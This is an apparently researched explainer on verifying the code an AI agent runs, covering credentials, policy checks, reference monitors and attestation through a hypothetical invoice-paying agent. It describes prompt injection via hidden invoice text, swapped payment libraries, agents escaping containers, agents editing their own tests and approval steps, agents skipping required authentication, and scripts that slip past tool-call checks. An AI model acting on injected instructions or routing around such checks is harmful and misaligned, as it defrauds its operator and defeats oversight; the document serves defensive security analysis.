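# Verifying What Code an AI Agent Actually Runs: What Identity, Policy Checks, Monitoring and Attestation Can Guarantee

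## What "the code an agent runs" means, and who can vouch for it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and move money, and anyone who relies on one (a bank, an auditor, the company itself) may want to know which program is acting. This is harder to establish for an agent than for ordinary software because different people supply its parts, some of those parts are not programs, and the agent may write new programs while it works.

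A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares each one with the company's purchase orders and asks a bank's payment service to transfer the money. It holds a credential, a secret that the bank accepts as proof that a request comes from this agent. A policy check, which applies rules to allow or refuse an action before it happens, refuses any payment above 5,000 euros. The agent writes each payment to a log. The agent, policy check and log are all on a virtual machine that the company rents from a cloud provider.

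### The parts of an agent

The model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. An inference program loads the weights and uses them to produce text from input text, which is all a model does. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's page for developers who build on its Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own".

An agent acts through a program called the harness, which runs the model in a loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools it can use. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The harness carries out the operation with those arguments, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. In one turn of the invoice agent's loop, the model might request the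 payment tool with a supplier's account number and the amount 1,240 euros. The harness then runs the function that contacts the bank, and the model's next input includes the words "payment accepted".

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness to exclude both the model's weights and the environment the agent acts on. It also presents evidence that the harness makes a large difference, so someone who knows only which model an agent uses knows rather little about what the agent will do. On 50 tasks from the programming test SWE-Bench Mobile, the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The paper also cites a preliminary result from OpenAI that its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system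 prompt. That is the developer's own figure from a single security evaluation, so it should not carry much weight alone.

The table sorts the parts by whether the machine runs them as instructions or whether they only steer what other code does.

| Part | In the invoice agent | Runs or steers | Who could vouch for it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers behind the model | Steer: the inference program runs, and the weights shape its output | The company that trained the model, or whoever hosts it |
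| Harness | The loop, the 5,000-euro check, the log writer | Runs | Its publisher, and the company that configured it |
| Tools | Functions that read email and contact the bank | Run | The author of each tool |
| Prompt | The company's instructions, plus every email and invoice the model reads | Steers | The company for its own instructions; nobody for an incoming invoice |
| Code the agent writes | A short script that adds up a spreadsheet | Plain text until the harness executes it, then runs | Nobody, since it did not exist yet |
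| Remote services | The bank's payment service, or a model on another company's servers | Run on someone else's machine | The operator of the service |

The difference between running and steering matters most for rules. The company could write "never pay more than 5,000 euros" into the prompt, or it could enforce the same limit with a check in the harness that refuses larger amounts. As Gertler and colleagues point out, standing instructions are only context for the model, and a mandatory check has to sit in code outside the model's discretion. How long tampering lasts also depends on where it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) classifies the places where an attacker can plant bad behaviour: a malicious email normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, unless something copies it into memory or configuration, whereas a malicious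 script or software package stays on the machine like any other program and needs no model to take effect.

Text that a model writes can become part of the system that runs it, because some coding agents now write parts of their own harness. Gertler and colleagues describe how this could go wrong in small steps: an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool.

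A developer who uses a remote service cannot inspect the machine that does the work. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and some code execution on its own servers for developers who enable those tools, and sends them a record of what ran and what came back.

### The layers underneath

The harness and its tools belong to the application layer. They are ordinary software and get information about the machine only through the software beneath them, which is called the runtime. If the invoice agent's harness is a Python program, for example, an interpreter runs it with the help of libraries. The interpreter runs in a container, which gives it a private view of files and network but shares the operating system's kernel with other containers. The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every file read, network connection and request for memory. In a cloud, the kernel itself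 runs in a virtual machine, and a hypervisor divides one physical computer among many such machines. Firmware sits beneath the runtime and prepares the hardware before anything else loads, and the processor sits beneath the firmware.

A lower layer can alter the data a higher layer reads, because the higher layer has no other way to get it. To check that nobody has changed its payment library, the harness must read the file through the kernel, and an altered kernel can return the original file while the machine runs a different one. The hypervisor can likewise alter what the kernel reads, because it controls the memory that the kernel treats as its own. Processor designers build this ordering into the hardware. Arm chips, for example, number their privilege levels from 0 for applications, through 1 for the kernel and 2 for the hypervisor, to 3 for the most privileged firmware.

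*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) observes that a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can read the model's weights and the user's data in plaintext, whatever protections the application adds, and that a compromised cloud operator can silently change what a tool returns to the agent. Trusted execution environments, areas of memory that the processor isolates even from the hypervisor, are designed to protect against this kind of access.

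### Hashes, signatures and the trusted computing base

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an approved function should make it infeasible to find either an input that yields a given output or two different inputs that yield the same output. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the file. Changing the invoice agent's limit from 5000 to 50000 in the source code, for example, changes the file's hash. Security engineers call a hash of code or configuration a measurement when they take it before the code runs. Comparing measurements shows whether two copies match, but not whether the code is any good.

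A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer uses a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *digital signature*, a properly implemented signature lets people verify where the data came from, that nobody has changed it, and that the signer cannot plausibly disown it later. If the harness's publisher signs the hash of version 2.3, the company can use the signature to confirm that it has the publisher's version 2.3, but not to find out whether that version has bugs or whether a thief has the publisher's key.

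The third term, trusted computing base, covers every component that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. It helps to apply the term to one guarantee at a time. For the 5,000-euro cap, the components include the lines of code that compare the amounts, the rest of the harness, the interpreter and its libraries, the kernel, the hypervisor, the firmware and the processor. The model is not one of them if every payment has to pass the check and the model has no other way to use the credential. A component is called "trusted" because its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has good grounds for relying on it.

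### Hijacked agents and compromised runtimes

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the user who types the request, from indirect injection, where the user is honest and the instructions are in a web page or email that the agent reads. The attack works because the model receives both instructions and data as text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that harnesses typically feed tool output back to the model without marking how far to trust it, so the least trustworthy source can end up with the same authority as the company's own instructions. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues describe, a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot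 leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice agent a copy of a genuine supplier's invoice for 4,900 euros, adding a line in white type to claim that the supplier's bank details have changed and request payment to a new account. If the agent obeys, it is a hijacked agent, meaning that it follows an attacker's instructions although its code is unaltered. The credential is genuine, the amount is under the cap, and the log accurately records a payment of 4,900 euros to the fraudster's account. A hash of every program file on the machine would match the approved one. *Kairos* (2026) calls such an agent a "confused deputy", an older term from computer security, because it serves the attacker while staying within the authority it already has.

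Suppose instead that every invoice is genuine, but the fraudster has replaced the library through which the harness contacts the bank. The model requests a payment of 1,240 euros to the right supplier, and the check approves it. The library then instructs the bank to send 49,000 euros somewhere else, and the log may still show 1,240. This is a compromised runtime, meaning that someone has altered or replaced code beneath or around the agent. The model made no mistake, so training it to resist manipulation would not have helped. A hash of the library would have exposed the change, unless the attacker also controlled the software that computed or reported the hash.

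Researchers tend to study one of these failures and assume the other away. The attacker in *AgentVisor* cannot modify the agent, its tools or the environment that executes them. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a test of resistance to prompt injection, likewise excludes altered weights and direct access to the runtime process. In their survey of hardware protection, Forough and colleagues instead treat a malicious infrastructure operator as the main adversary, and they state that hardware isolation does not prevent the effects of prompt injection on the model. Results against one failure are therefore not evidence of how well a defence handles the other.

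Some cases are hard to classify as either a hijacked agent or a compromised runtime. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts compromised tools among the causes of the "hijacked authorized agent", alongside prompt injection and poisoned shared data. But if an attacker has replaced a tool's code, the code around the agent has changed, so the runtime is compromised even if the tool only returns misleading text. Swapped model weights are best treated the same way, because a hash of the weights file would reveal the swap. A hash would not reveal weights that someone poisoned during training, before anybody approved them, because the approved hash is that of the poisoned weights. A hijacked agent can also cause a compromised runtime. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents exploited bugs and misconfigurations to escape from containers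 and virtual machines. An agent that escapes may be able to change the software that was supposed to confine it.

### Who might cause each failure

An outside attacker starts with no access to the machine and can only supply content, which is enough to hijack the agent. To reach the runtime, the attacker needs something more, such as a poisoned software package that the company installs or a tool that becomes malicious after the company has vetted it.

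A developer can make either failure possible through carelessness alone. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 446 published security advisories for one agent program, OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers. It describes how ordinary coding faults defeat a safeguard that looks sound. For example, a loader may run an add-on's setup code before the permission check, or the check may come after the action it was meant to stop. In the local agents the paper describes, every stage of the harness also runs with the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one stage.

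The operator is whoever deploys the agent and sets its rules, here the company's own staff. A dishonest operator has little need to attack the system, because they can raise the cap themselves, or run a different harness with the same credential and tell the auditor it is the approved one. Threat models often leave out dishonest operators. *Kairos*, for instance, treats the operator as trusted, which is reasonable for a company protecting itself but much less so for a bank or an auditor that has to take the company's word.

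A cloud insider works for the provider that rents out the machine. Forough and colleagues assume that an infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and the configuration of the physical hardware, and can therefore read and change any virtual machine's unprotected memory. An insider with this access can compromise the runtime without sending the agent any messages.

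### Four questions for a verifier

Anyone who wants to verify the invoice agent may be asking one of four questions. The first is *Who is calling?* The credential helps answer this, and the bank can check it on every request, but it does not show what software is using it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity documents while running a compromised model in a manipulated environment.

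The policy check shows what was approved, for instance a payment of 1,240 euros to a named supplier. That approval applies only to the request the check received, and the bank may receive a different one.

*What was loaded?* To answer this, the verifier needs hashes of the harness, the libraries and the layers below them, from a source that those layers cannot forge. Remote attestation addresses this question by having hardware or firmware sign the hashes for a distant party. In the example of the agent hijacked through white type in an invoice, all the hashes would be correct, but attestation would not have prevented the loss of the 4,900 euros.

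*What was done?* The company wants to know which payments left its account, to whom and for how much. Both the agent's log and the bank's statement record this, but the statement reaches the company without passing through the agent's machine.

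## What an agent's identity and credentials prove

Before the bank acts on a payment request from the invoice agent, it checks the agent's credential. The cryptography is mature, and someone without the right key has practically no chance of passing the check. But how much the bank learns about the agent depends on what the issuer examined before granting the credential.

Two standards cover much of current practice. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth gives a program limited permission to act for someone else. They can work together. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, reports that the payments company Block uses both in production.

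### Issuing a SPIFFE identity

Engineers increasingly treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that has to identify itself to other programs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, and it requires every agent to have exactly one identifier. The invoice agent's identifier might combine the company's domain with the name "invoice-agent". Since anyone can claim a name, the draft also requires a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key.

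SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, issues such a credential in four steps:

1. An administrator registers the identifier on a SPIRE server, along with the properties a process must have to claim it. Otsuka and colleagues mention the user ID that the process runs under, the hash of its container image and details of the cloud machine.
2. A small SPIRE program on the virtual machine proves to the server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the server validates this proof with Amazon.
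3. The harness asks the local SPIRE program for a credential. It presents no password, as the software vendor Evertrust explains in a technical guide. The kernel supplies the process number and user ID, and the local program looks up the rest, such as the container image.
4. If the properties match the registration, the server signs a certificate containing the identifier, a public key and an expiry time. The harness holds the matching private key.

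This improves on a password in a configuration file, because another process on the same machine cannot get the invoice agent's identity just by requesting it. But the server never examines the harness. According to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, the verification covers the infrastructure and how the workload got onto it. To verify how the workload got there, the server relies on facts from the kernel, and an altered kernel can attribute the right user ID and container image to any process. Even if the kernel is unaltered, the image hash identifies only what the container started from. If someone replaces a library inside the running container, the hash stays the same.

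### OAuth tokens and decentralised identifiers

In the OAuth case, the company registers the agent with the bank's authorization server, and an employee in the accounts department approves the access the agent needs. The agent then authenticates to the server and receives an access token, which is usually signed data containing the agent's permissions and an expiry time. The agent sends this token with each payment request.

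If the agent reused the employee's token, the bank could not tell the agent from the employee. An "on-behalf-of" exchange avoids this. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, the agent submits its own credential together with the employee's token, and the server returns a new token that names the employee and the agent in separate fields. This works for one step of delegation, but if the invoice agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, no deployed protocol can prove who authorised the third agent's action.

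The authorization server has even less evidence about the machine than the SPIRE server does. It requires a valid credential from the agent and somebody's consent, and neither depends on what code the agent runs.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, work without a central issuer of names. The holder proves control of an identifier with a key, and other parties can add signed statements about the holder, called verifiable credentials. One proposal in Otsuka and colleagues' survey puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's DID document, so that changing the model would invalidate the identity. This is closer to verifying code, but the hash in the document is only a reference value, meaning the hash that the approved model should produce. Someone still has to hash the model that the machine has loaded. If the agent's own software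 does that, an altered version of the software can report the expected hash.

### What the bank checks

The simplest credential is a static API key, a long password that a program sends with every request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or service with a copy can use it. Bearer tokens have the same weakness because a service accepts them from anyone who presents them.

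A stronger method requires the agent to prove that it has a private key. With mutual TLS, the agent and the bank each present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching key when they open an encrypted connection. That proof covers only the connection, which may end at a proxy in front of the bank's payment service. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe proof tokens, which the agent signs for a particular message and recipient. OAuth has a similar extension, DPoP, in which the agent signs each web request, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

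The bank verifies the issuer's signature on the credential and checks that the credential has not expired. It then uses the public key in the credential to verify the agent's signature, checks that the message is not a replay of an old one, and looks up whether this agent may make this kind of payment. If every check passes, the bank knows that the sender could use the private key and that an issuer it trusts had earlier linked that key to the invoice agent, but it does not know which program used the key.

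On an ordinary day, the invoice agent asks the bank to pay a supplier 1,240 euros. The harness signs the request, the bank's checks succeed, and the right supplier gets the money.

Now suppose the agent reads the fraudulent invoice for 4,900 euros and obeys its hidden instruction to pay a new account. The same harness signs the request with the same key, so the bank's identity checks succeed again. Otsuka and colleagues call this "puppeteering" and note that a hijacked agent's credentials remain valid throughout. The credential is also accurate here, because the request does come from the invoice agent.

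In the third case the fraudster has replaced the payment library with one that turns a request for 1,240 euros into one for 49,000. The altered library runs inside the harness's process, so it can use the private key. When the certificate expires, the altered software can get another, because its user ID and container image still match the registration. Moving the key into a security chip would prevent the fraudster from copying it to another computer, but the chip would still sign whatever the software on this machine sent it.

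### What the 2026 surveys found

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its content, meaning the model weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the next tool call. They rate SPIFFE as production-ready, but only for establishing identity. Most of their examples concern hijacked agents.

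*Who Governs the Machine?*, which classifies the risks of machine identities and the controls for them, covers the compromised runtime in more depth. It distinguishes a credential, which proves the identity, from attestation, which proves the integrity of the environment presenting it. Khandavilli (2026), a product manager for Microsoft's confidential-computing services, made the same point in a conference talk, using the example of a payment-approval agent. He said that agents can authenticate but "cannot prove what actually ran". The claim deserves some suspicion because Microsoft sells a remedy for this problem, but it follows directly from how the protocols work. A certificate with a name, a key and an expiry time contains no information about the state of the program using the key.

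The surveys also contain evidence that the model should have no part in deciding whether to check a credential. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a test in which agents with DIDs were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed that one of them would not authenticate the other, although their stated policy required it. The researchers behind the test attributed this to the models treating the policy as a negotiable instruction. A single run is little evidence of how often this happens. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials at all, since an attacker could use prompt injection to make it disclose them.

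### What code signing adds

Unlike a credential, which identifies the caller, a code signature identifies the publisher of a file, and a computer can verify it before installing the file. If the fraudster had swapped the payment library on the download server, this check would have detected the change, unless the fraudster also had the publisher's signing key.

A valid signature does not prove that the signed file is the one that runs. A computer that checks signatures only at installation will miss a library that someone replaces later. Some systems check again whenever they load a file, but the checking software is part of the runtime, so an altered kernel can defeat it. The bank has even less assurance because it sees neither the file nor the result of the check.

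The more rigorously a signer evaluated the code, the more assurance the signature gives about its quality, as *Who Governs the Machine?* notes about skills, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Skills that are harmless on their own may still let an agent leak data when it combines them.

AI developers can sign records of how a model was trained, fine-tuned and deployed, as well as the finished files. Otsuka and colleagues describe two supply-chain tools, SLSA and Sigstore, that can produce such records in verifiable form. The records help a verifier decide which hashes to accept as approved, but the verifier still needs a trustworthy hash from the running machine to compare with the approved ones.

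### How identity limits the damage

Credentials still matter because identity controls can greatly reduce the harm from an agent whose code nobody has verified, especially when a party outside the agent's machine enforces those controls.

Suppose the bank issues a token that allows payments of up to 5,000 euros, and only to suppliers on an approved list. The bank will then refuse the altered library's request for 49,000 euros. It will also refuse the hijacked agent's payment of 4,900 euros, because the fraudster's account is not on the list. It can do both without knowing anything about the agent's code or instructions. NIST mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that supports this kind of detailed permission. But an attacker who controls the runtime can still do anything the token permits, such as paying a real supplier three times.

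An action can be traced to a particular agent only if each agent has its own identity. If five agents share one API key, the bank's records cannot show which of them made a payment, and the company cannot cut off one without cutting off all five. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

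If each agent has its own identity, the company can revoke one agent's access as soon as it notices a suspicious payment, before it knows whether a malicious email or altered code was the cause. A protocol called CAEP lets the issuer notify the bank immediately, so the bank can stop accepting the token before it expires. The company still needs monitoring to notice the problem in the first place.

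Short credential lifetimes help mainly against theft. A stolen token that expires in ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than an API key that works for years. The company can also keep credentials in a vault, a separate service that makes calls for the agent, so that an attacker on the agent's machine cannot steal them. Neither measure removes an attacker who is still in the runtime, because the altered software can keep renewing the token or calling the vault.

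### Attestation before issuance

The issuer can close part of the gap by requiring evidence about the code before it signs a credential. Kasselman and colleagues describe issuance as the time to check that an agent and its environment meet the organisation's requirements. The evidence may include software measurements or a processor-signed report from a trusted execution environment. Depending on the result, the issuer can refuse the credential, issue it with a different identifier or make it expire sooner. It can repeat the assessment at every renewal.

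The bank then has indirect evidence about the code, but only from the time of the last assessment. Suppose the issuer checks the invoice agent at 9:00 and gives it a one-hour certificate. If the fraudster replaces the payment library at 9:05, the bank will accept the agent's requests for another 55 minutes. The evidence may also have been some minutes old when the issuer received it. The bank may therefore rely on evidence as old as the certificate's lifetime plus the evidence's age at issuance, which is 70 minutes for a one-hour certificate based on ten-minute-old evidence. Renewal at 10:00 helps only if the new evidence covers the library as it is at that time, because a hash from when the machine started would still match.

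The issuer must also make sure that the private key belongs to the environment it assessed. Otherwise the company could pass the assessment on a clean machine and copy the key to another. Otsuka and colleagues say that binding a credential to one trusted execution environment makes such cloning more expensive, but that an operator can still replicate these environments across machines.

With SPIFFE, the company that runs the agent often runs the credential issuer too. This suits a company that wants to protect itself from outsiders. It gives little assurance to a bank that doubts the company, because the company's administrators decide what to register and which evidence to accept. Kasselman and colleagues allow credentials to carry attestation evidence, which would let the bank examine that evidence directly, but they do not require issuers to use any particular kind of assessment.

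Standards bodies have not settled how closely an agent's identity should depend on its code. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper NIST published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware or software, and how anyone would enforce this. The proposed project focuses on agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which are the harder case that a bank faces. The paper received more than 600 formal responses and the demonstration project is still being planned, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments but no project description yet.

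The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a document of its own, which is still unfinished. The group's specification for binding keys to workload identities is further along. It was in last call, a final round of review, at the IETF's July 2026 meeting, where workload attestation had a five-minute slot on the agenda.

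## Policy checks on tool calls

The bank's identity checks gave the same result for the honest payment and the fraudulent ones because they verify only who sends a request. A policy check examines the requested action, so it can stop a hijacked agent with a valid credential from breaking a rule. But the check covers only actions that pass through it, and an agent can act in many ways that bypass it.

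### One payment, step by step

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that checks every tool call, and they set out its procedure in pseudocode. If the invoice agent ran on this harness, the payment of 1,240 euros would go through six steps:

1. The model outputs a structured request with the name of the payment tool, the supplier's account number and the amount.
2. The harness parses the request. It decodes the arguments and finds the function that the tool's name refers to. If this fails, the model gets an error message and nothing runs.
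3. The harness goes through its rules in a fixed order: built-in prohibitions, the limits of the current mode (a read-only mode refuses anything that writes), restrictions on this run, the company's own rules, and finally some defaults. It stops at the first rule that decides the case. Here that is the company's rule, which allows payments up to 5,000 euros and denies larger ones.
4. The verdict is "allow", and the harness logs it. The alternatives are "deny", which sends the model a refusal, and "prompt", which asks a person to confirm.
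5. The harness calls the payment function. It logs the start of the call, and then its completion or failure.
6. The harness removes anything the model should not receive, such as secrets, and adds the result to the conversation.

The model affects the outcome only through its request in the first step. The log entry for a completed call shows only that the payment function returned without an error. An altered library could have changed what the bank received, and the entry would not show it.

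### The reference monitor

Computer scientists worked out what such a check needs long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how one computer could safely hold both secret and unclassified data when some users might write hostile programs. It recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt a program makes to use data, devices or other programs against a table of what that program may do.

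Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this:

- The system must always invoke it. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the mechanism can also switch it off.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two conditions.

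Anderson then applied the conditions to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this limit whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, for instance to read a file, so it failed the "always invoked" condition. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. It was also not tamper-proof, since testers had repeatedly broken into it. Anderson thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

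### Three places to put the check

A developer can put an agent's policy check inside the agent's own process, in a separate gateway, or in the operating system.

An in-process check is a function that the harness calls before it runs a tool. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit can work this way. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, it attaches to hooks that agent frameworks such as LangChain already provide. The check has the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation, so its rules can be precise. The harness calls it for every tool call that takes the normal route, but not for anything else the process does. Any library in the same process can also easily tamper with the check by overwriting the function or its rules. The rule engine may be small enough to verify, but its trusted computing base also includes the harness and the whole runtime.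 Jin and colleagues explicitly assume that the application around the agent and the enforcement mechanism are trustworthy and that the operating system behaves as documented. They offer no defence against a fully compromised host, kernel or operating-system account.

A gateway is a separate program, preferably on another machine, that forwards tool calls to the services that carry them out. An altered library in the harness cannot rewrite the gateway's rules. The gateway also checks the request after it has left the harness. Suppose a check inside the harness approves a payment of 1,240 euros and the fraudster's library then changes the amount to 49,000. If the gateway receives the altered request, it can refuse it. But requests are certain to pass through the gateway only if the network blocks every other route to the bank. The gateway can be a fairly small program, but it runs on its own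 operating system, which someone has to trust.

Checks in the operating system's kernel are the hardest for a program to avoid, because every file access and network connection goes through the kernel. On Linux, developers can add these checks with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel. The processor protects the kernel's memory from ordinary applications, so a hijacked agent cannot alter a check without first breaking into the kernel. However, the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than Anderson considered verifiable. A kernel check also has little information about what an action means. It can detect that a process has connected to the bank's address, but it cannot read the payment inside the encrypted connection.

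None of the three placements meets all of Anderson's conditions for everything an agent does. A gateway comes closest to meeting them for one kind of action, such as payments, if nothing else can reach the bank.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of any mechanism that observes a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls, operating-system access controls and most policy checks on agents work this way.

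Schneider represents one run of a program as a sequence of steps, σ, and all the runs the program could produce as a set, Π. A policy may in principle concern the whole set. But a monitor observes only the run in progress, so it can enforce a policy only if three things are true:

- The policy judges each run separately. In symbols, the policy holds for Π exactly when some test p(σ) holds for every σ in Π.
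- A violation is final. If a run has failed the test after some number of steps, no later steps can make it pass.
- Every run that violates the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these requirements are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. The 5,000-euro cap is a safety property, and so is a limit of 20,000 euros a day, though the monitor has to keep a running total for the day to enforce it. "The company eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because however long the agent delays, it could still pay later.

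Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. Suppose the company wants the agent's emails to reveal nothing about its confidential prices. Whether an email reveals a price depends partly on whether the agent would have written something else if the price had been different. A monitor can't check this because it observes only the run that took place, so it can only enforce a stricter substitute. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. His monitor starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks any harmless message the program tries to send after reading a file.

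Later researchers showed that monitors able to suppress or insert individual steps can enforce somewhat more. Agent checks often work this way, refusing one call and letting the agent continue. They still depend on two assumptions that Schneider states for his own monitors: the program cannot change the monitor's state, and the monitor's input matches what the program does. In the file-reading example, the monitor has to recognise every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

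A policy check can therefore enforce only rules that can be decided from the events it receives. When the hijacked invoice agent requests its payment of 4,900 euros, the event consists of an account number and an amount. The check can use these to apply a cap or a list of approved accounts. But it cannot enforce "pay only if the supplier really changed banks", because the event does not show whether the supplier did.

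### The Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's toolkit intercepts tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents, and applies written rules to them. Microsoft claims that 99% of decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that this is the time for evaluating the rules. For a single agent in a single process, that is all the delay the toolkit adds, but messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for cryptography and the network. Both delays are small compared with the time a large model usually takes to reply, so speed is not a good reason to leave out the check.

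The limitations page also lists several gaps:

- The toolkit does not connect actions that are harmless separately. If the rules allow an agent to read the customer database and to post on Slack, it can post the customer list in a public channel.
- The audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.
- If a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows everything, and its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". An error while evaluating a rule, by contrast, leads to a refusal.
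- The toolkit is "application-layer middleware" and does not isolate anything at the level of the operating system or hardware.

The policy engine is a library inside the agent's process, and nothing protects it from other code there the way the processor protects an operating system's kernel from the programs above it. The launch announcement's picture of the engine as "the kernel for AI agents" is therefore misleading as a description of security. Microsoft recommends putting containers and network restrictions beneath the engine.

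A newer module, the Agent Control Specification, partly addresses the problem of sequences. Microsoft defines eight points at which a harness should consult the rules: when the agent starts and shuts down, when input arrives and output leaves, and before and after each call to the model or a tool. In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent may not write to people outside the company. Before sending, the harness passes the tool's name and the recipient's address to the rule engine, which returns "deny". The harness must then apply that verdict. Rules can also take earlier actions into account, but only if the harness includes them in the snapshot it submits, so in Schneider's terms the program under observation keeps the monitor's memory. A rule such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file" therefore depends on the harness to report the reading.

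Microsoft's *Securing MCP* also reports how often agents broke rules without such a check in an internal test. The test used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate, based on the security organisation OWASP's list of agent risks. With safety instructions only in the prompt, the violation rate was 26.67%, which could be either 16 of all 60 prompts or 12 of the 45 adversarial ones. A vendor's blog post, PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, reports a rate of 0% on the same scenarios with the toolkit.

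The difference is large enough to support the conclusion that enforced rules work better than requests to the model. The absence of violations is much weaker evidence of how well the toolkit would work elsewhere. A fixed rule will always block the actions it describes, so the result depends on how well the rules fit the test scenarios. Microsoft also ran the test on its own product. Even if the prompts were a random sample of real attacks, 60 trials without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 5%. The test covered only attacks through prompts, not altered code.

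### Actions that never reach the check

Suppose the fraudster uses the invoice to persuade the agent to write a short script, supposedly to add up a spreadsheet. The agent asks its shell tool to run the script. The policy check receives the command "python totals.py", which the rules allow. The script then runs as an ordinary program, so it can read the agent's credential from a file, connect to the bank and order a payment of 49,000 euros, all without making another tool call. The 5,000-euro rule is correct and nobody has tampered with it, but the policy check never applies it to the payment.

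Reading the script before it runs would help only if the text showed what the script will do, and it may not, because a script can download more code after it starts. A script can also leave a background process running or schedule a job for later, so that the harmful action happens after the approved call has ended.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool server, a direct network connection or a job handed to a scheduler. They defined eight designs for checking an agent's actions, from no check to a check in the kernel, and worked out which paths each design covers. The table leaves out paths whose coverage depends on how a company sets up the system.

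| Where the check is | Paths it checks, out of 15 | What its rules can use |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Contents of the request |
| The same gateway, with other network access blocked | 1, and the block stops direct connections | Contents of the request |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tool servers, with other network access blocked | 3, and the block stops direct connections | Contents of the request |
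| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Values of the arguments |
| Kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and process history |

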